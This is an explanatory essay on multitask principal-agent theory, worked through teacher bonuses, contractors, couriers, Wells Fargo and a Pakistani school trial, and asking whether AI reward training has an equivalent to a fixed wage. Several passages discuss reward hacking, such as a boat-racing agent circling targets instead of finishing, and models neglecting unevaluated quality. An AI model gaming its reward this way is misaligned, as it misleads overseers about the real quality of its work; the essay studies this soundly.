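# Salaries and weak incentives where quality is hard to measure, and whether AI training has an equivalent

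## What are weak incentives, and what do they have to do with training AI?

In economics, an incentive is weak, or "low-powered", when a worker's pay rises little or not at all with measured results. The standard example is a schoolteacher on a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) took it from a dispute of the time over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder and take more interest in their pupils. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that standardized exams cover and give up whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or improving pupils' speech and writing. They argued that a fixed wage would work better than a bonus tied to the few parts of learning that a test can measure. The paper gives a mathematical model in which the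 critics can be right, even where good measures exist and workers respond strongly to money.

AI developers also shape behaviour with scores that capture only part of what they want. The economics of the teacher's bonus may therefore apply to AI training. If so, it matters whether training has anything like the teacher's salary.

### One job, three contracts

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal, and the party that does it, who may have other aims, the agent. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the examples of a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. The principal usually cannot see how hard or how carefully the agent works, so they rely on a performance measure, which is an observable signal such as test scores, units produced or services billed.

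A simple contract pays a fixed amount plus a rate multiplied by the measure. The rate is the incentive strength. If the rate is zero, the agent earns a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary, and the same job makes a convenient illustration, with invented figures:

| Contract | Fixed pay per week | Rate per word | Pay for 2,000 words | Extra pay for 500 more words |
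| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piece rate | $0 | $0.50 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Mixed | $500 | $0.25 | $1,000 | $125 |
| Salary | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

The writer earns the same under all of them in an ordinary week. Suppose she has one afternoon left and can either pad her article with 500 words or phone a source about a claim she doubts. The editor can count words, but nobody will notice a missing phone call unless the claim turns out to be false, and perhaps not even then. The call costs her $250 in lost pay on the piece rate, $125 on the mixed contract, and nothing on the salary. This is an example of effort substitution, in which a reward for one task makes time spent on another more expensive.

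However, the salary does not reward the reporter for making the call. It only means that she no longer loses money by making it. She still has to be willing to check claims without a bonus, and economists' models allow for this by assuming that agents will do some work willingly. A fixed wage depends entirely on that willingness, which is the agent's baseline motivation. Holmström observes that most employees are on fixed pay, and that firms still control them by other means, such as rules and the way they divide up jobs.

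Economists call it a multitask problem when a job, like the reporter's, has several valuable dimensions but a measure that covers only some of them. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises true value. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers and checked their figures daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. By the figures Holmström cites, the fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but damaged its reputation and cost it $185 million in penalties.

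### What "reward" means in AI training

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. A pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions. According to OpenAI's post *expanding on sycophancy*, the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources.

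In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward often starts from human raters, who look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. No company can hire enough people to judge every answer that training produces, so developers fit a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the usual method, in which the reward model gives each answer a single score and the gap between two scores sets the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. A one-point lead makes it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores from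 the reward model, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model (the model as it stood before this stage).

Rewards can also come from automatic checks, such as a program that runs tests on a piece of code or compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. These checks are less susceptible to flattery than human raters are, but they cover only what somebody thought to include.

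Human approval has been the measure in this work from early on. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes AI agents trained on human feedback to play video games. A bar on the screen shows how much each agent predicts a human evaluator would approve of its current behaviour. That approval did not have to match the game's score. In one racing game, the researchers trained the agent to keep level with the other cars, even though passing them earned points.

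In AI training, a reward is a score used to adjust the model's parameters. The model receives no money and signs no contract. A teacher who wants a bonus decides what to do about it, and if the school withdraws the bonus, only her reasons for acting change. Training changes the model itself, so the behaviour it produces persists after the scoring stops. The finished model receives no reward when it answers a question from the public.

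*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes another difference. Human agents have their own interests, and the principal has to give them a reason to put those interests aside. An AI agent gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals are the same. They still conflict when the reward the designer wrote down differs from what the designer meant. The paper's example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The outcome resembles what happened at Wells Fargo, but it is less clear how similar the causes are, since the branch managers knew what the bank wanted.

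### The argument from doctors and lawyers

One optimistic argument about AI starts from the professions. Patients rarely know whether a diagnosis was right, and clients rarely know whether a better lawyer would have won the case, so they go by whether they feel well served. Doctors and lawyers therefore depend largely on the approval of people who know less than they do, yet most of them still treat the illness and argue the case. Approval might then be enough to train AI systems to do real work as well. This matters because training on approval is the easiest method to attempt. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes the simplest plausible strategies for making AI do what people want as having people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then training the model to produce actions that score well.

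The economist Robin Hanson made a related case about clever agents in general, rather than about approval, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that machine learning would widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the things people care about. Hanson replied that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and typically find that principals lose only a modest amount by relying on them. He wrote that it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by hiring more capable people to run the kingdom.

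Those modest losses depend on the principal being able to foresee trouble from a bonus and drop it. In the basic version of the models that Holmström sets out, the principal can forecast how the agent will respond to any contract, and chooses accordingly. The findings are therefore weaker evidence about a principal who cannot foresee the trouble or has no contract with weak incentives to offer.

The sceptical reply to the argument from the professions is that professionals are only weakly rewarded for what can be measured. A salaried hospital doctor whose patients leave slightly happier this month earns the same as before, so she has little reason to use her skill to please them. AI training, by contrast, repeatedly searches for whatever raises the score and reinforces it. On this view, people's good conduct under weak incentives would be weak evidence of how a model behaves under strong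 ones.

Parts of this reply have been published. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the teacher example to reward design and conclude that focusing only on the measurable task may degrade performance on the unmeasurable one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likens a reward to a contract that cannot cover every case, and concludes that nobody can be sure what the trained system is optimizing. The closest formal version is a preprint by Wang and Huang (2026), *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They treat a model as dividing limited effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that, whatever the training method, such a model puts less effort into the unevaluated dimensions than its designer would want. The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one. It does not establish that the shortfall is large, or that the model would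 have been better with less training.

For the reply to succeed, four things have to be true:

1. Strong rewards on a partial measure draw work away from what the measure misses, by enough to matter.
2. Professions tie pay loosely to measured results for that reason.
3. Under loosely tied pay, professionals look after the parts of the job that nobody measures.
4. AI training has no counterpart to loosely tied pay.

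Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about the harm from strong rewards applies when tasks compete for the agent's time and attention. If the lessons that raise test scores also make pupils more curious, a bonus for scores does no harm and may help. Similarly, rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics could make it less candid about uncertainty, or it could improve its reasoning of every kind, and we can't tell which from the theory without evidence.

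Another, older explanation for salaries is that employers pay fixed wages because workers dislike income that varies with luck. A model has no income, so if dislike of risk explains why professionals receive salaries, we cannot draw a lesson for AI from the professions. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their argument does not require the agent to dislike risk. It could therefore apply to machines, but this does not prove that it explains the salaries we see. Many doctors, however, are paid for each service they deliver (fee-for-service), and many lawyers bill by the hour. Where they work well under such strong incentives on volume, they are evidence against the reply and for the optimists' view.

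Even when workers are paid a salary, the salary may not be what produces good work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays per box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. She walks around the vase, because she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind by breaking it. Her pay per box is as strong an incentive as any robot's, but law and custom supply what the contract omits. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes a range of human intuitions, including some about kindness, to an innate "Approval Reward". If either account is right, the reply is wrong to credit the salary. That does little to support the optimists, because a model trained on approval need not have the worker's conscience or her fear of dismissal.

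In Wang and Huang's model, weaker incentives can only help, but this depends on an assumption about baseline motivation. The model treats an AI's behaviour as a blend of the evaluation's priorities and the designer's true ones, so an AI that gave no weight to the evaluation would do exactly what the designer wants. A real AI without reward-based training continues text and may have seen some good examples, but it may not look after unmeasured quality as well as the model assumes.

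The KL penalty is one possible counterpart to the salary, since it holds the model near its earlier behaviour. Designers could also weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed than its engineers could provide, so that the much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers still has some effect. They add that it may sometimes be right to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether, as a school does when it records test scores but pays its teachers a fixed salary.

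## When is a fixed wage better than paying for results?

A school that records test scores may still be right to leave them out of its teachers' pay. Roughly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, a fixed wage is better when the measured and unmeasured parts of a job compete for the worker's time, the unmeasured part is worth a lot, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of it without a bonus. If any of these conditions fails, paying for results can be better.

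### A teacher, a test and a bonus

A teacher, for example, might have two tasks. She puts effort t1 into teaching basic skills, which a test measures, and effort t2 into teaching higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Her work is worth B(t1, t2) to the school. It costs her C(t1, t2), the amount of money that would compensate her for the tiredness, boredom and lost free time. This cost can be negative if she enjoys the work.

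The school can't observe t1 or t2. It sees a test score x, which equals t1 plus a random error with variance s1², and it pays her

pay = α1·x + β

where β is a salary and α1 is the rate per point, or the incentive strength.

Because the score is partly luck, so is her pay, and the model assumes that she dislikes this. The number r measures how much. Under the paper's assumptions about the error and her attitude to gambles, an uncertain income is worth its average minus ½·r times its variance. The variance of her pay is α1²·s1², so the contract is worth

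α1·t1 + β − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·α1²·s1²

to her, and B(t1, t2) − α1·t1 − β to the school. Add the two together and the pay cancels, since the school spends whatever she receives. What remains is the surplus:

B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·α1²·s1²

The best contract is the one with the largest surplus, because the two sides can use the salary β to divide the surplus so that both gain. The rate affects her effort, but the salary does not.

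Pay thresholds work badly when people can watch their own results come in. Holmström describes a salesperson who has already reached her monthly target, or has no chance of reaching it, and so saves her next sales for the following month. At a constant rate, the next sale is always worth the same to her. He and Milgrom had proved in 1987 that pay that rises in a straight line with results is the best contract when the agent can adjust effort continuously in this way, though Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls the assumptions behind the proof quite strong. If the teacher made a single choice of effort for the whole year, the school could do better with a threshold. Gibbons describes a contract with a normal wage above some low score and a harsh penalty below it, which can give nearly full incentives with almost no risk. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) recommend the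 straight-line model for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching it further.

### What sets the best rate

C1 is the teacher's cost of doing slightly more of t1, given what she already does, and C2 is the same for t2. She does more of t1 until the extra cost equals the extra pay, so she stops where C1 = α1. Nobody pays her for t2, so she does more of it only while she enjoys doing more, and stops where C2 = 0.

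Three more quantities describe how these costs change. C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task becomes more tiresome as she does more of it. C12 measures how much an extra unit of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other. When C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes and there is effort substitution. When it is negative, they are complements, which might happen if preparing pupils for the test also made it easier to teach them to think.

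Now suppose the school raises the bonus by enough to get one more unit of t1. Since C2 has to stay at zero, t2 falls by C12/C22. The school gains B1, the value of a unit of t1, and loses B2·C12/C22, the value of the t2 that she has given up. The teacher's own cost rises by C1, which equals α1. (Giving up a little t2 makes no difference to her, because she had stopped at the point where she didn't mind either way.) The net gain is

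B1 − α1 − B2·C12/C22

To get that unit, the school has to raise the rate by C11 − C12²/C22. If t2 stayed put it would take C11, but the fall in t2 relieves some of the pressure on her time. Dividing the net gain by this amount gives the gain from each unit added to the rate. Against it stands the extra risk she bears, which is r·s1²·α1. At the best rate the two are equal, and solving for α1 gives the paper's equation (7):

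α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The top line is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom line can only shrink the rate, and it grows when the teacher dislikes risk more (r), when the test is noisier (s1²), and when her effort responds less to money (a larger final bracket). If the tasks don't interact, C12 is zero and the formula becomes B1 / (1 + r·s1²·C11), the result from the older theory of single-task jobs.

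A more accurate test changes only the denominator of the formula. If the numerator is zero, the best rate is zero however good the test, so fixed pay can be best in the model even where good measures exist and workers respond to money. The formula also leaves out any direct effect that one task has on the value of the other. Pupils may well need both kinds of teaching, but the best rate depends on whether the two compete for the teacher's effort.

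If the school also had a poor measure of higher-order thinking, it could encourage such thinking either by paying for that measure or by cutting the bonus for basic skills, so that she gives up less by spending time on anything else. Holmström argues that some cut is always worthwhile when the tasks are substitutes. If the school pays the full value of basic skills, the last unit of t1 is worth exactly enough to make up for the effort it takes her. The school therefore loses almost nothing by having slightly less of it, while the gain on the other task is more than negligible.

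### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Leave risk out (r = 0), and let

C = ½(t1² + t2²) + 0.5·t1·t2 − 3(t1 + t2)

B = t1 + 2·t2

The last term of the cost reflects how much the teacher likes the work, and the first bit of either task is worth 3 to her. Because of the middle term, each unit of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other by 0.5. A unit of higher-order thinking is worth twice as much to the school as a unit of basic skills.

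On a fixed wage she stops where both extra costs are zero, so t1 + 0.5·t2 = 3 and t2 + 0.5·t1 = 3, which gives 2 units of each. The school gets 2 + 4 = 6. Her cost is 4 + 2 − 12 = −6, so she would give up 6 in pay rather than lose the work. The surplus is 6 − (−6) = 12.

At a piece rate of 0.75, the first equation becomes t1 + 0.5·t2 = 3.75 and the second doesn't change. She now does 3 units of basic skills and 1.5 of the rest.

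| Rate | Basic skills (t1) | Higher-order thinking (t2) | Value to school | Cost to teacher | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | −5.625 | 11.625 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −4.5 | 10.5 |

At a rate of 0.75, the school gains nothing and the teacher has a less pleasant job. Average test performance still rises by half, so the bonus would look like a success to anyone who saw only the scores. The surplus is 12 − (2/3)·α1², which is highest when the rate is zero. Equation (7) also gives a rate of zero, because C11 and C22 are 1 and C12 is 0.5, so the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

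The fixed wage is the best contract only because the school can't measure both tasks. If it could, and paid 1 for basic skills and 2 for higher-order thinking, the teacher would do 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, for a surplus of 14. The fixed wage produces 2 less because it doesn't encourage extra work on higher-order thinking, where it is worth most.

The result also depends on what the unmeasured task is worth. If t2 is worth 1 instead of 2, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.5 and the best rate is 0.5. That rate raises the surplus only slightly, from 10 on a fixed wage to about 10.17. Adding risk back weakens the case for a bonus further. With r·s1² equal to 4, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the best rate falls to 0.125.

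If t2 is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, meaning the school would fine her for good scores. That wouldn't work, because a teacher can easily keep scores down. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can lower the measure without effort, the best feasible rate is zero. In this example a fixed wage is therefore best whenever t2 is worth 2 or more, not only when it is worth exactly 2.

### When even a tiny bonus is a mistake

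The teacher's two tasks compete only partly. In many jobs the worker has a fixed number of hours to divide, so an hour spent on one task is an hour less for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this version to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can be very disruptive for the homeowner. Such clauses are clearly possible to write, since commercial construction contracts often include them.

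Let t1 be the contractor's effort on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and t2 his courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which she can't. (The paper numbers them the other way round.) The model makes three assumptions:

1. His cost depends only on total effort, t1 + t2, and not on how he divides it.
2. He likes working up to some total T, which is greater than zero. His cost falls until T and rises after it.
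3. The job's value B rises with both kinds of effort, but is zero if t2 is zero. A house finished on schedule by a builder who paid no attention to anything else is worth nothing to her.

Under Proposition 1, the best linear contract then pays only a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

On a fixed wage, he works T in total and doesn't care how he divides it, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions. She picks the division that gives the most value, B*, which is more than zero because T is more than zero and she will put some of it into t2. His pay carries no risk, so the surplus is B* − C(T).

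If the rate on t1 is positive, the worker can raise his pay by moving hours there from t2 at no extra cost to himself, so he moves all of them. With t2 at zero, the job is worth nothing, and the surplus is zero minus his cost and any cost of risk. His cost is lowest at T, so the surplus is at most −C(T), which is less than B* − C(T).

With a negative rate, he sets t1 to zero and t2 to T. The homeowner could have asked for the same division on a fixed wage, without any risk in his pay, so a negative rate can't be better for her, which completes the proof.

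A one-cent bonus would shift all of the contractor's hours to the task that earns it, just as a thousand-dollar bonus would, so the homeowner can't start small. If she could measure the quality of his attention, she could pay for both tasks, but only at the same rate, because he would abandon whichever paid less. Holmström notes that a noisy measure of quality then lowers the best rate for both tasks, including the one she can measure perfectly. If she can't measure quality, the best rate for both is zero.

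The proof depends on each assumption. Perfect substitution means he loses nothing by moving an hour from one task to the other. If switching is a burden to him, as it was to the teacher, a small bonus moves only some of his effort, and equation (7) determines whether the bonus is worth offering. The assumption that t2 is essential means the work is worthless to the homeowner without it. If she valued an hour of either kind equally, so that B = t1 + t2, she wouldn't care that he had abandoned t2, and paying him 1 per unit of t1 would be ideal.

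According to the paper, houses and offices differ because commercial construction is more standardized, so commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They can therefore reward speed without sacrificing quality. The paper also mentions that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline clause and could also explain the difference.

### What the worker does without a bonus

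The second assumption, that T is greater than zero, means that the agent is motivated to do some work even without incentive pay. Economists had usually assumed that an agent would do nothing without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this did no harm in models with one task, because the best incentive rate is the same however much the agent would do without incentive pay. With several tasks, this baseline motivation can determine which contract is best.

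If T is zero, Proposition 1 holds only trivially. The contractor does nothing on a fixed wage and neglects the essential task on any bonus, so the job is worthless under every contract. The fixed wage is better only because it avoids paying for useless work.

A fixed wage works in the teacher's example only because she has some baseline motivation. If we remove her liking for the work by dropping the term −3(t1 + t2), she does nothing on a fixed wage and the surplus is zero. At a rate of 1, the full value of basic skills, she does one unit of t1 and no t2, for a surplus of 0.5, which is low but the most any rate can achieve. Equation (7) doesn't apply here because it assumes that she does some of both.

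Now let the first bit of either task be worth h to her, where h was 3 before. A fixed wage gives a surplus of 2h + (2/3)·h². For a teacher who doesn't much like her work, the best alternative is still a rate of 1. She then spends all her effort on the test, and the surplus is ½(1 + h)². The two surpluses are equal when h is about 0.46. Below that, the school should pay the full piece rate, and above it, only the fixed wage. A mild bonus is never best in this example.

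At the crossover, a teacher on a fixed wage does about 0.31 units of each task, compared with 2 in the original example. So a fixed wage can be better even when baseline motivation is modest, if the unmeasured task is valuable enough. The 0.31 figure comes from invented numbers, and real schools could be on either side of the crossover.

Baseline motivation means that the contractor will work T hours and also divide them however the homeowner asks, because he has no preference about the division. If he slightly preferred chatting to plastering, he would follow that preference on a fixed wage, and she would get T hours divided in the wrong way. Similarly, a salaried teacher may spend the hours she is willing to work on whatever interests her, which might not be what her pupils need.

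Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in passing that a fixed wage gives the ideal result when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, meaning that the agent's private cost is the principal's benefit with the sign reversed. Wang and Huang make much the same assumption about AI. Most salaried workers are presumably somewhere between this agent and one who does nothing.

### Employees and contractors

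Under a fixed wage, a worker does T hours of well-directed work and no more, even when further hours would be worth having. Proposition 2 compares this loss with the cost of paying for results, and the comparison explains why firms pay some people as employees and others as independent contractors.

In this model, a courier can spend effort on deliveries (t1) or on looking after the van (t2). Deliveries bring in B(t1). Looking after the van preserves its value by V(t2), which nobody can measure well because the market value of a used asset is hard to judge until it is sold. The courier is a contractor if she owns the van and an employee if the firm does, and the owner bears any change in the van's value. As before, her cost depends only on her total effort, and she is happy to work up to T.

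The proposition applies when both tasks matter enough. More precisely, the surplus from dividing T well between them must be at least as large as the surplus from spending any amount of effort on either one alone. It then has several parts:

- If the firm owns the van, the best contract pays a fixed wage. Any bonus for deliveries would make her neglect the van completely.
- If she owns the van and this is the better arrangement, her contract pays a positive rate for deliveries. She already has every reason to look after the van, so with no rate she would neglect the deliveries.
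- Employment is better for some values of her risk aversion and of the noise in the two tasks, and contracting is better for others. When either her aversion to risk or the noise rises, the balance moves towards employment.

The last part follows from who bears the risk. A contractor's income varies with both her deliveries and the price of her van, and the cost of this risk to her grows without limit as the noise grows. If she is an employee, the firm, which is indifferent to risk, bears it all. With no noise, a contractor who received the full value of her deliveries would do exactly the right amount of both tasks, whereas an employee on a fixed wage never does, because she stops at T.

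The incentives for a worker's different tasks should therefore be strong together or weak together. Paying by the parcel would lead an employee to neglect the van, but it suits an owner-driver, because owning the van gives her a strong incentive to look after it. Paying her a salary would be as much of a mistake as paying the employee by the parcel. The paper also applies similar reasoning to limits on outside work and to the division of tasks between jobs.

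Holmstrom and Milgrom cite two patterns that fit. In the electronic components industry, many firms used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales to the company and kept the remainder, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profits.

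Neither pattern tests the theory, since the firms chose both the ownership and the pay and could have had other reasons for doing so. The proposition's zero rate for employees also depends on a simplified cost function. According to a footnote, the rate may be above zero with a more general function, though it will still be lower than the contractor's. Another simplification is that the choice between the two arrangements depends on the worker's dislike of risk, which Proposition 1 does not. According to the paper, a measure that captures value imperfectly can impose a similar cost on someone who doesn't mind risk.

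### Measures that point the wrong way

The economist George Baker analyzed this other problem in a 1992 paper and developed the analysis in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), which describes any performance measure with two numbers, one for its risk and one for its distortion. Gibbons gives a simple version that includes only distortion.

The agent takes two actions, a = (a1, a2), at a cost of ½(a1² + a2²), or ½|a|² for short. The true value of the work is f·a = f1·a1 + f2·a2, where f1 and f2 are how much a unit of each action is worth. The measure is g·a = g1·a1 + g2·a2, where g1 and g2 are how much a unit of each action raises the measure. Random errors affect both, but they average out and the agent doesn't mind them. Pay is a salary plus b times the measure.

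An action ai raises pay by b·gi per unit, and an extra unit costs the agent ai, so the agent chooses a = b·g. In words, the agent puts effort into each action in proportion to its effect on the measure, and the true weights f have no influence. The surplus is b·(f·g) − ½·b²·|g|², and the rate that makes it largest is

b = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of weights, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths is a matter of scale. If the measure moves a lot when true value moves a little, each point of it deserves less pay. The cosine is the part that captures distortion. It is 1 when the measure rewards actions in exactly the right proportions, and 0 when the measure and the true value have nothing to do with each other.

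Suppose a bank's staff can sell accounts that customers want (a1) or open accounts that nobody asked for (a2). Only the first has any value, so f = (1, 0). Fake accounts are easier to produce, so a unit of effort on them adds twice as much to the count, which gives g = (1, 2). The best rate is 1/5.

| Rate | Effort on real accounts | Effort on fake accounts | Measure | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
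| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

At rates above 0.4, paying for the measure is worse than not paying for it. In this model the break-even rate is always twice the best rate, so a bank that pays slightly more than the best rate loses little, while one that pays several times the best rate loses heavily. If the bank could pay for real accounts alone, it would get a surplus of 0.5. Paying for the count yields at most a fifth of that, and this fraction always equals the square of the cosine. The bank can recover the rest only with a better measure, not by adjusting the rate.

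True value in the table rises with the rate throughout. A high rate is a bad idea because the bank has to compensate people for the effort they spend opening useless accounts. Strong incentives lower true value in this model only when the wasteful action harms the bank. Suppose each unit of effort on fake accounts loses the bank as much value through damage to its reputation as a unit on real accounts brings in, so that f = (1, −1). The best rate is then −0.2, and any positive rate makes the bank worse off even before counting the cost of effort. At f = (1, −0.5), the gain and the harm cancel, and the count is useless as a basis for pay. The harm from fake accounts at Wells Fargo was presumably well above that level.

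Gibbons uses Baker's model to show that a performance measure can be closely correlated with what matters and still be a poor basis for pay. A division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so managers paid a bonus for earnings would neglect the long run. The correlation comes from luck that affects both, while the bonus affects what managers choose to do. The principal needs to know which actions paying for the measure would encourage, and past data from people who weren't paid for it may not show that. A similar geometric model describes rewards in reinforcement learning.

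In Baker's model, a pure fixed wage is never optimal if the measure is even slightly aligned with the employer's goal. This result depends on two assumptions. Agents do nothing unpaid, so a bonus can't displace work they would have done anyway, and, as Gibbons warns, the cost function rules out effort substitution, where actions compete for the agent's attention. Relaxing only the first assumption doesn't change the result. If the bank's staff already did some honest work for its own sake and a bonus added effort on top, the value would be higher by the same amount under every contract, and 0.2 would still be the best rate. Distortion alone therefore justifies weak incentives, while the case for no incentives rests on baseline motivation and effort substitution together.

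### When strong pay is right

If preparing for the test makes the rest of teaching easier, a bonus does better than a fixed wage in the teacher's example. Change her cost to ½(t1² + t2²) − 0.5·t1·t2 − (t1 + t2), so that C12 is −0.5. She still does 2 units of each task on a fixed wage, but a bonus for basic skills raises both. The numerator of equation (7) is 1 + 2 × 0.5, and the best rate is 2, which is twice what basic skills are worth to the school. The surplus rises from 8 on a fixed wage to about 10.7. Paying more for the measured task than it is worth makes sense here because the school has no other way to pay for the unmeasured one.

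The sign of C12, which shows whether effort on one task makes effort on another harder or easier, is an empirical question, and it may differ between teachers. One teacher could spend the afternoon on either drills or discussion, while another has pupils who can't follow a discussion until they can read. Critics of test-based pay assumed the first case, and its supporters perhaps had the second in mind.

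Later theory hasn't made the best contract any easier to find. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study agents with several tasks, such as a manager with several projects, where the tasks may be substitutes or complements. They find a different kind of misallocation, in which effort is too concentrated and the agent takes too little risk. They also call the best incentive schemes generally "fragile" to small changes, so a principal who has the details slightly wrong may do much worse than the theory predicts. That is a reason for caution about strong incentives, and about any finely calculated contract.

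A more basic objection is that workers may learn something from the contract itself. In the 1991 model, the teacher learns nothing new from the school's choice of a piece rate. Klein's (2012) blog post *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* describes work by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List that drops this assumption. The usual prediction is that a sales clerk paid on commission will let the shop's displays get messy. Al-Ubaydli and his colleagues argue that paying by results also signals that the employer is good at monitoring in general. The clerk may conclude that somebody will notice the displays too, and keep them tidy. If so, a bonus on one task can raise effort on another even when the two compete for the same hours, an effect that equation (7) leaves out.

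## Do rewards for test scores and output counts harm the work that is not measured?

Bonuses for test scores usually raise the scores, but it is harder to tell whether they harm the rest of a pupil's education. One large trial found small signs of harm, while in another, pupils also improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. In Chinese factories, a bonus for output lowered the quality of the goods, but the effect was clear only for workers whose basic pay was flat.

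### Test-based and manager-judged bonuses in Pakistan

The most direct test on teachers took place in about 230 private schools in one Pakistani school system. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, randomly assigned each school one of three ways of setting teachers' raises for 2018. In the control schools every teacher received a 5% raise, which is close to a fixed wage. In the other schools a teacher's raise depended on her rank among her colleagues, from zero for the bottom few to 10% for the top tenth. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' test results. In the rest, the principal or vice-principal ranked them by judgement, after telling each teacher which four to ten things would count.

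All three schemes cost the school system the same. The two bonus schemes gave the same raises for the same ranks, so they differed only in how they measured performance. The test-based measure compared each pupil with everyone in the system who had started at the same level, which gave teachers of weak pupils a fair chance. At the school system's request, the manager-judged group had four times as many schools as the test-based group or the control group. Those two groups had only a few dozen schools each, so their results are less precise.

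The school system also expects its teachers to develop love of learning, ethical behaviour, global citizenship and inquisitiveness, which its exams don't cover. At the end of the year, the researchers asked pupils to rate statements about each of these aims and asked whether they would like to change schools. They also filmed 6,800 hours of lessons and scored the teaching on a seven-point scale.

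The table shows the effect of each bonus compared with the flat 5% raise. Test scores and survey answers are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much pupils differ from one another. The last column gives the probability (p-value) of a difference between the two bonuses at least as large as the one observed if both had the same effect.

| Outcome | Test-based bonus | Manager-judged bonus | p-value for the difference |
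| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test scores (SD) | +0.092 | +0.086 | 0.89 |
| Test questions from outside sources (SD) | +0.119 | +0.086 | 0.43 |
| Index of non-test outcomes (SD) | −0.033 | +0.017 | 0.09 |
| Love of learning (SD) | −0.088 | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| Teaching quality (seven-point scale) | −0.071 | −0.002 | 0.10 |
| Minutes of test preparation in a 20-minute observation | +0.58 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
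| Days the teacher was at school | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

Both bonuses raised test scores by about 0.09 SD, which would move a median pupil to about the 54th percentile. Brown and Andrabi note that this is close to the average that Pham, Nguyen and Springer found in their 2020 meta-analysis of merit pay for teachers. Drilling for the school system's exams can't explain the gains, because scores rose at least as much on questions from international tests and on material from earlier school years, neither of which those exams cover.

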